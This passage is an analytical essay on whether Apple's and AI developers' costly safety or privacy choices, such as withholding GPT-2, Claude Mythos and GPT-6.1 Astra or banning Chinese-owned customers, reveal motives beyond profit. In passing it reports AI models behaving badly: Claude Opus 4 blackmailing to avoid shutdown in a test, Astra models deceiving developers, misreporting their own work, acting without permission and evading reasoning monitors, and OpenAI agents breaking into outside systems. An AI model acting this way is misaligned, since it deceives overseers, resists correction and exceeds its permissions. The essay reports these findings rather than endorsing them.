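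The feature survives in a modified form. A Paris judge declined to suspend it in January 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that, starting with iOS 27.2, apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania can use only a new window, in which "Reject" replaces "Ask App Not to Track". Publishers elsewhere in the EU may choose it. The German advertising federation ZAW complained in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that the German commitments fall short, while Reuter (2026) argued in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that they weaken a protection that had worked well for users.

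None of the authorities had to determine Apple's motive, but the best evidence of it comes from the French case. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, told the competition authority that marginal changes to Apple's window would have made the second request unnecessary while protecting users just as well. A company that cared only about privacy would have had no reason to prefer the version that harmed others more. Apple may have had an innocent reason, such as wanting one simple window worldwide or distrusting publishers' explanations. But the complainants had gone to the French authority in October 2020, six months before the launch, so Apple knew about the burden on publishers when it went ahead.

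### Where privacy would have cost Apple most

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser. It paid $20 billion in 2022, about a sixth of Apple's operating profit, according to court records from the American government's antitrust case against Google. The payment is a share of the revenue from search advertisements shown to Safari users, so Apple earns money from the kind of business its privacy campaigns criticise.

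Testimony in the same case showed that Apple had held talks with DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, about making it the default in Safari's private browsing mode. John Giannandrea, an Apple executive, opposed the idea, partly out of a reasonable concern that DuckDuckGo might be less private than it claimed because it relied on Microsoft's search engine. Apple could also argue that many users would have switched back to Google, leaving Apple with a large loss and users with little extra privacy.

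In China, protecting customers' privacy would have put Apple's access to the market at risk. A 2017 law required companies to store certain data inside the country. In 2018 Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese customers to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. These accounts can include photographs, messages and contacts. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China and said that it kept control of them, but security experts told the New York Times in 2021 that the arrangement would make it nearly impossible to keep the Chinese government out. In the 2017 financial year, Apple had made about $45 billion, a fifth of its sales, in Greater China, which it defines to include Hong Kong and Taiwan. It also depended on Chinese factories. Switching off iCloud in China might have pushed customers towards local services with no better protection.

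The job-market model helps compare these decisions with the tracking prompt. Suppose that giving up Google's payment would have cost Apple $20 billion a year and returned $2 billion in goodwill. If Apple had given it up, observers could have concluded that it valued the resulting privacy, or something else besides profit, at $18 billion a year or more. Since Apple kept the money, they can conclude only that it valued that privacy at less than $18 billion. Even a company with a serious commitment to privacy, valuing it at $5 billion a year, would have kept the money.

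The private return on the tracking prompt may have covered its whole cost, in which case even a company that put no value on privacy would have introduced it. Apple's record is therefore compatible with anything from indifference to a considerable attachment to privacy. Only a privacy measure that cost Apple more than it returned could have ruled out indifference. Apple has often called privacy a fundamental human right, but its record shows that it does not treat privacy as a principle that no amount of money can outweigh.

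### What carries over to AI companies

Observers can apply two checks from the tracking case to an AI developer that supports a safety rule. They can ask whether the rule binds the developer's own products as tightly as its competitors', and whether a version that burdened competitors less would have protected the public equally well. These checks matter for AI laws because compliance costs may burden small companies more than large ones.

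An AI developer has less power to impose such a rule than Apple had. Apple controlled the only practical route to iPhone users and could change the terms for every app with a software update. An AI developer that wants to bind its competitors must persuade them or a legislature, and the competitors can object before the rule takes effect.

AI developers also differ from Apple in how much of their own business a safety sacrifice affects. Tracking was central to Meta's business and marginal to Apple's, so Apple could restrict it at little cost to itself. An AI developer makes its money from the same models that create the danger, so if it withholds one, it gives up part of its main product. That is more likely to leave the company worse off overall than a restriction that falls mainly on another company's business.

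| Ledger | Refusal to unlock the phone (2016) | Tracking prompt (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | Legal fees, public anger, and the risk of penalties or a hostile law | Engineering work, angry developers, possibly lost commissions, and later fines of about €249 million |
| Private returns | Brand, and fewer future demands from governments | Brand, harm to rivals, and growth in Apple's own advertising |
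| What was foreseeable | The benefit to the brand, which Apple's lawyers had described in October 2015; the size of the penalties was uncertain | The harm to rivals, which publishers had complained about before the launch; the growth in advertising was likely but its size was unclear |
| What a purely profit-seeking company would have done | Possibly the same, though a cautious one might have complied quietly; weak to moderate evidence of motive | Probably the same; very weak evidence of motive |

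## Holding back finished models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales of its main product. The loss depends partly on the developer's lead, since customers can't switch to an equally good model if no competitor has one. The loss also depends on spare computing power. Suppose a developer's chips earn $1 billion a month running its current models and would earn $1.2 billion running the new one. If every chip is busy, a two-month delay costs $400 million. If the developer has enough idle chips to run the new model alongside the old ones, and customers for both, the same delay costs $2.4 billion.

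A delay can also benefit the developer by keeping it out of court, freeing chips for other work, leaving time to improve the model, or making customers want the model more.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

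OpenAI had let some journalists try GPT-2 before the announcement, and the Guardian reported in its headline that it might be "too dangerous to release". Many researchers were irritated. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. In August two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so withholding the model could have delayed a determined propagandist by only a few months.

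Holding back GPT-2 lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers but almost no money, because it had nothing to sell until the following year. It saved no computing power, since people would have run the model on their own machines, and releasing a text generator for anyone to download carried little risk of a lawsuit. The main private return was attention, which came at a useful time. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Nobody can say how much GPT-2's fame contributed to that, but a laboratory that cared only about money would have had good reason to hold the model back too. OpenAI's fear of misuse may still have been sincere, and it was reasonable when nobody knew what people would do with such a program.

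### The Claude of 2022

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The next model they withheld, the first version of Claude, got no headlines. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei has since said that he wanted more time for testing and worried about starting a race between developers.

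The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI hurried partly because of rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and for years afterwards Claude had far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT. If Anthropic had gone first, it might have had some of ChatGPT's audience, which would have been worth billions of dollars.

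However, Anthropic could not have foreseen a loss of that size in 2022. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and its success surprised the people who had built it. Earlier experience was discouraging. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 after three days of ridicule for the false information it made up, and Google kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the public partly to protect its reputation. If Anthropic expected an early release to earn it $30 million, its decision to wait showed only that it valued the delay at $30 million or more, even if the delay turned out to cost $3 billion.

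Anthropic also benefited from the delay. During those months it developed constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and it used this method in the version of Claude it eventually sold. It was a small company and might have struggled to serve a large audience in 2022. It also avoided the embarrassment Meta suffered. The delay was not especially long by the standards of the time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and refining it before release.

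Anthropic didn't advertise the decision, which sets it apart. An unannounced delay cannot impress customers or officials, or make anyone impatient for the product. If Anthropic expected no publicity, it expected a smaller private return than an announcement would have brought, so the delay is better evidence of some motive other than profit. Bénabou and Tirole's anonymous donors earn admiration for the same reason.

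This argument has limits. Anthropic did disclose the delay a few days before it began selling Claude, and a patient company could have planned that from the start. Outsiders also know about the decision mainly from Anthropic. Developers probably hold back models quietly all the time because the models are unreliable or too expensive to run, and the public is more likely to hear about a delay if the company can later say it acted on principle.

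*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper published in October 2023, praised the delay, contrasting it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, was one of the paper's three authors. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising a competitor's, and told colleagues in an email that it was damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner later said that Altman had misled other directors in an attempt to remove her. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for several reasons, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board.

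Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation for restraint had become valuable by 2023, at least with regulators. But it is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected in 2022, because the company could hardly have predicted that an OpenAI director would praise it in a published paper. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic handled its next important delay very differently. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the company had no plans to make it generally available, because the model was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker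 crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would find such flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

Anthropic let eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model for defensive work, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and reported that the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

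There is good evidence that the danger was real. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, who had no reason to flatter Anthropic, fixed flaws that the model had found. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Simon Willison, a programmer with no stake in the company, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Four months after the announcement, OpenAI faced a similar problem with its own model.

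A real danger does not rule out a commercial benefit, and the restricted release had several:

- **Liability.** If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals, the victims might have sued Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so a free-for-all would have exposed flaws in the products of Anthropic's own distributors.
- **Computing power.** After the credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. A high price doesn't prove a high cost, but a model that costly to run might have overwhelmed Anthropic's chips if everyone had been able to use it.
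- **Improvement.** Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos to the public.
- **Demand.** The announcement advertised the model's abilities to everyone, and the credits let some of the world's largest software companies try it. A credit also costs Anthropic only the computing power behind it, which may be much less than its face value.

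Restricting access had another advantage, because a model that only vetted partners can use is harder to copy. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, observes in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that competitors, mostly Chinese, copy through distillation soon after release.

The delay also probably cost Anthropic little. In June, it expected many other developers to need another 6 to 12 months to build comparable models. While its lead lasted, customers who couldn't get Mythos had no better model to switch to, and many would have kept paying for Claude Opus. Anthropic had meanwhile begun selling Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan code for flaws, and the publicity around Mythos almost certainly helped it.

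### Fable and the access order

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing such abilities to the public would require very robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails. According to mythos.one, an unofficial guide to the models, Fable passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed.

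The two statements can be reconciled. The safeguards that Anthropic said it lacked had to block attackers without obstructing defenders, and handing whole categories of questions to a weaker model is a cruder solution. But a reader of the earlier statement would not have expected a public release within days. The delay lasted nine weeks and ended while Anthropic was still describing the safety problem as unsolved.

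Users soon found a way around the guardrails. The American government then ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In a statement quoted by Thompson, Anthropic said that the technique it had seen exposed a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other publicly available models could find them without a workaround. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had apparently reported the problem. White House officials accused Anthropic's leaders of taking national security too lightly.

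The order did not last. By September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, customers could buy a successor, Fable 5.1, through the main cloud services, while access to Mythos 5.1 still required vetting. Even so, releasing the model carried a commercial risk that withholding it had avoided.

Thompson sympathises with people who regard Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering for marketing. But after using Fable, which made competing models feel "small and dumb", he could believe that the cautious roll-out was justified. He also asks why a company that believed its own warnings would release Fable at all and then fight a government that was acting on them. He answers first that a developer whose models become interchangeable with cheap copies may never recover what it spent on them. He adds that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to pursue its business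 aggressively. On this view, the caution was both warranted and good for Anthropic, and a company in that position has to choose between safety and profit only when the two conflict. They arguably conflicted when Anthropic released Fable before it had the safeguards it wanted.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI faced much the same decision as Anthropic had in April. Its tests could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand testing and suspend internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had other reasons for caution, including a break-in that summer by its own agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which it paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic declined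 to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for approved testers. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had called it the company's most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted of it. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task, Astra never attacked, while its predecessor had done so 56% of the time. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing people to deceive software developers.

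The institute published that finding on 28 September. On the same day, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before it continued, sometimes with outside tools that might not be safe.

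The timing was bad for sales. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI had a strong competitor in the market. But it lost only one product. It still sold GPT-6 Astra, and that autumn it released two cheaper models from the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra. It also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, so it kept the results of the expensive early stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

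OpenAI also had little computing power to spare. Fortune reported that in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its systems. As in the example of the busy developer, a company that is turning customers away loses less by withholding a model than a company with idle chips does. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had been cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, releasing it would have eased the shortage, and withholding it would have cost OpenAI more.

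The legal benefit is easier to see. OpenAI's agents had also gained access to Australian government medical data, and Jackson criticises the company for taking weeks to tell officials. If OpenAI had knowingly released a model more deceptive than the last one, and it had then damaged a customer's systems, the company's lawyers would have had a difficult case to defend, and prospective investors would have noticed.

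OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon, although OpenAI thought some testers had missed its last-minute improvements.

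It is less clear that the extra weeks made the model safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitored its reasoning. These omissions look a lot like the dishonesty for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. The rejected model may have been much worse, in which case the delay achieved something. But OpenAI's standard seems to have been roughly that a new model should be no less safe than the last, which had just alarmed the British government's testers.

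### Warnings as advertisements

LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, makes a similar charge against the whole AI industry to the one Anandkumar made against OpenAI in 2019. It argues that safety reports have become a marketing tactic, because the public treats a dangerous model as a capable one. Its main example is a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and usually resorted to blackmail. The story spread around the world, as a slightly better benchmark score would not have. LeiTech points out that such reports tend to appear on launch day, and compares them to smartphone benchmark scores, which some manufacturers learned to inflate.

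The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A safety report is most useful when people can first use the model, so a sincere company would also publish it then. Companies know that frightening results attract journalists, but a warning about a model nobody can buy works as advertising only if it helps sell the company's other products or a later version of the model. OpenAI had no products in 2019, so GPT-2's fame could help it only with investors and recruits. Anthropic had a full range of models on sale in 2026 and released a version of Mythos after two months, so it had much more to gain from the publicity.

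How well a warning promotes a model also depends on what it warns about. Anthropic said that Mythos could find flaws that experts had missed for decades, which is a danger but also a skill that any company with code to protect would want. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work and overstepped its instructions, which are defects that few businesses would want even in a very capable model. OpenAI's announcement therefore resembles a product recall more than an advertisement, although the company also said the model was its most capable yet.

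Jackson anticipates the accusation that OpenAI shelved the model to excite investors, and gives two replies. The first is that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. The second is that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, as OpenAI must have known. The second reply is stronger because it concerns the return OpenAI could have expected. If investors react badly to warnings, a company that cares only about its share price has a reason to keep quiet and fix the model in private.

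A company in that position might still have made an announcement, because customers expected a new model in October and would have asked where it was. In 2022, by contrast, nobody outside Anthropic was waiting for Claude.

| Ledger | Claude, 2022 (quiet) | GPT-2, 2019 (announced) | Mythos Preview, 2026 (announced) | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 (announced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | The chance to launch before ChatGPT, worth billions in hindsight | Goodwill among researchers; almost no money | Nine weeks of public sales, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | About a month of sales of one model, and some customers to Anthropic |
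| Private returns | A better product and less risk of embarrassment; brand, but only later | Publicity while it was looking for investors | Enterprise trust, brand, demand for later models, less legal risk, protection from copying, possibly relief for scarce chips | Less legal risk, a cheaper and better successor, some enterprise trust, possibly relief for scarce chips |
| What was foreseeable | A modest loss; little or no publicity | The publicity, since journalists had early access | Most of the returns, and a lead that made waiting cheap | Angry users and nervous investors, but also the danger of another incident |
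| What a purely profit-seeking company would have done | Unclear: Google held its chatbot back and OpenAI released one. Moderate evidence of motive | The same. Almost no evidence | Probably a similar restricted release, perhaps a shorter one. Weak evidence | Possibly the same, or a quiet repair and a later launch. Weak to moderate evidence |

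## Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. It already refused to sell in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese groups could still buy Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic gave up these customers indefinitely, whereas a developer that holds back a model can usually sell it, or a successor, a few months later.

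The new majority-ownership test targets these subsidiaries and counts both direct and indirect stakes. For example, a Dutch software firm would fail the test if a Singapore holding company owned all of it and a Beijing company owned 60% of the holding company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. As worded, the rule also excluded Volvo Cars, because the Chinese group Geely owned most of its shares.

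Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where it operates or what its staff want. On that view, selling to a subsidiary in Singapore is no safer than selling to its parent company in Beijing.

### The lost sales

If the executive's estimate of "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" meant $250 million a year, Anthropic was giving up about 5% of its sales, based on its August 2025 run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of more than $5 billion. The loss looks larger compared with the revenue Anthropic had already received, which was $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

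The later cost is hard to estimate because Anthropic grew so fast. A constant loss of $250 million a year would have been less than 2% of the $14 billion annual revenue run rate reported in Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). But if Chinese-owned customers had kept their 5% share, they would have spent about $800 million in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion. They might well have spent less. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, said that Chinese groups had already been choosing locally developed AI.

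Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since Anthropic could save the computing power that had served these customers or sell it to others.

Anthropic's own figure for the loss has risen slightly. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, put it at "several hundred million dollars". The increase may reflect Anthropic's growth, but Amodei was also trying to convince the Pentagon of the company's loyalty, which gave him a reason to choose the larger figure.

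### Distillation

The private benefit Anthropic acknowledged most openly was protection from distillation. A developer that distils a strong model sends it many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In one published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper versions.

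Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Together they had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful material for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

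In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

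Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, though that would not explain the mid-2025 date.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. They are right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal. Anthropic's complaint is that the three developers did not have permission. Its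 terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without its consent, and the developers had used false accounts.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures can't settle this because they count attempts to copy, not how much the copying contributed. Chinese developers also have work of their own that others want. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models, though the Chinese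 companies had published those models for others to use.

Anthropic has a financial interest in this dispute whichever side is right. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, it warned that copying could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch products more cheaply (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). Denying Claude to Chinese developers can also slow their programming work. The American agencies found that MiniMax's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check the company's software.

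### Chip controls and standing in Washington

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Anthropic has consistently supported these controls. Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). This position cost Anthropic little because it buys chips and doesn't sell them. Chipmakers such as Nvidia lose the sales, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors struggle to get computing power. On its own, support for the controls looks much like raising rivals' costs.

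When Anthropic turned away its own Chinese-owned customers, it accepted the kind of loss it was asking Nvidia to accept and avoided an obvious charge of hypocrisy. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* relayed the company's view that the loss was necessary to draw attention to the risk and to press for export controls. If so, Anthropic gave up part of the revenue to make its lobbying more persuasive. A company that sincerely feared Chinese military AI would do that, and so might one that wanted its competitors to have fewer chips.

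Anthropic later used its findings about distillation in the same campaign. It argued that much of Chinese developers' rapid progress came from copying American models, and that copying on such a scale requires advanced chips. This was a reply to people who had taken that progress as proof that chip controls don't work. Reuters, by contrast, concluded that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers build on their American rivals' abilities. Both can be partly true, since a developer that distils needs fewer chips than one that starts from scratch but still needs many.

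The ownership rule could also have earned Anthropic credit with security officials. Amodei tried to use it that way in the February 2026 statement, listing the lost revenue alongside Anthropic's work for the military and intelligence agencies. The attempt failed, and within a week the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But in September 2025, Anthropic could reasonably have expected a rule against Chinese companies to please officials in Washington.

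### How customers got around the rule

Some Chinese companies got around the rule. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had given employees Claude accounts that they reached through a network connected to its Singapore business. ByteDance let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Other users went through cloud services or disguised their location. These methods violated Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

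Developers that wanted to distil Claude could buy access from resellers, which the American agencies say are known as "transfer stations". One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones to make the distillation harder to spot. The agencies reported that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, nine months after it introduced the ownership rule.

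The rule may still have made copying slower and more expensive, though nobody knows how much distillation would have occurred without it. The leaks reduced both the protection Anthropic obtained and the revenue it gave up, since a ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription still paid Anthropic.

After announcing the ban, Anthropic tried to find the customers it covered. It tightened checks on new accounts and closed those it caught, and in March 2026 it ran what an employee called an experiment against account abuse. Reports followed of hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users in China, and Alibaba then told its staff to stop using the tool, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Closing an account that outsiders don't know about loses money and earns no publicity, so this enforcement is better evidence than the announcement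 that Anthropic wanted more than credit for the ban. The motive is still ambiguous, because enforcement also protects Claude from being copied.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI already didn't offer its products in China, but Cook described Anthropic's rule as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. The rule was new because it restricted customers based on their ownership as well as their location. There is little public sign that OpenAI or Google has since adopted the same test. Anthropic seems not to have expected them to, since it told the Financial Times that it would lose business to rivals.

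### The case for the policy

The security concern was reasonable. Semafor cited a Wall Street Journal report that a wide range of Chinese companies were helping the army adopt advanced technology, from underwater drones to systems for making decisions in combat. According to Amodei, some customers Anthropic cut off were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on that list since January 2025, although it called its inclusion a mistake. An AI developer can't easily find out what a parent company does with the software its subsidiary writes, and with a rule based on ownership, the developer doesn't need to.

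In September 2025, the month of the new rule, Anthropic also detected a hacking group that it believed the Chinese state supported. The group had manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The episode shows that the danger was real, although an ownership test would not stop hackers who lie about who they are.

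Distillation raises a safety problem whatever one thinks of China. A developer that copies Claude's skills is unlikely to copy the safeguards that make Claude refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the developer then publishes the copy for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it.

There is also a safety argument against the policy. Anthropic can monitor Claude customers for misuse and close their accounts, but not after they switch to a Chinese model. RTÉ noted that American developers' absence from China had already helped domestic models grow. The policy also turns away many harmless businesses. These objections make its overall benefit uncertain, but a company worried about Chinese military AI could sensibly have adopted it.

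### Why the cost doesn't settle the motive

When Anthropic held back the first Claude, the extra safety came from testing, and the commercial benefits were largely separate. With the ownership rule, much of both benefits comes from slowing Chinese developers, which helps Anthropic's sales and, by Anthropic's account, reduces the danger. Evidence that the rule slows them therefore cannot show whether Anthropic wanted the safety or the sales.

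Whether protection from copying could have covered the cost depends on how much copying the rule stopped and how many sales the copies threatened. Suppose Anthropic gave up 5% of its sales, and those sales were as profitable as the rest. If the rule stopped all copying, it would pay for itself if copies would otherwise have taken at least 5% of Anthropic's sales. If it stopped only a tenth of the copying, copies would have had to threaten half of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic knew in 2025 that Chinese companies were good at getting around its restrictions, which was why it changed them. It probably didn't expect protection from copying to repay the whole cost, though a modest benefit from that protection, combined with goodwill in Washington and tighter chip controls, might have repaid it.

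If copying had been its only concern, Anthropic could have barred just Chinese AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned carmakers and shops. Most of the $250 million must have come from uses other than copying, because the 16 million copying exchanges Anthropic detected would have brought in only $16 million even at a dollar each, which is probably too high a price. Barring all Chinese-owned companies therefore suggests that it had another aim as well. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all develop AI and may have accounted for much of the lost revenue, which a narrower rule would also have given up. A blanket rule is also easier to enforce when distillers hide among ordinary customers.

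The ledger for the ownership rule is as follows:

- Gross cost: perhaps $250 million a year in sales, or about 5% of revenue at the time, minus the cost of serving those customers and whatever they went on paying through other routes.
- Private returns: some protection from copying, harm to Chinese rivals, a stronger case for chip controls, and a better regulatory position, which didn't last.
- What was foreseeable: the lost sales, some of them to American competitors; widespread evasion; and approval in Washington. Anthropic could not have counted on any of the returns being large.
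- What a purely profit-seeking company would have done: probably barred AI developers and kept its other Chinese-owned customers, or left the rules as they were, as OpenAI appears to have done. The rule is weak to moderate evidence that Anthropic valued something besides profit, and weaker evidence that this was AI safety and not American advantage.

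## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Five months after Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned customers on grounds of American security, it came into conflict with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal business. Anthropic could estimate in advance the sales it would lose by turning away Chinese-owned companies, but it had to guess at the losses from this refusal, because they depended on how far officials would go and how much the courts would let them do.

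### The contract and the ultimatum

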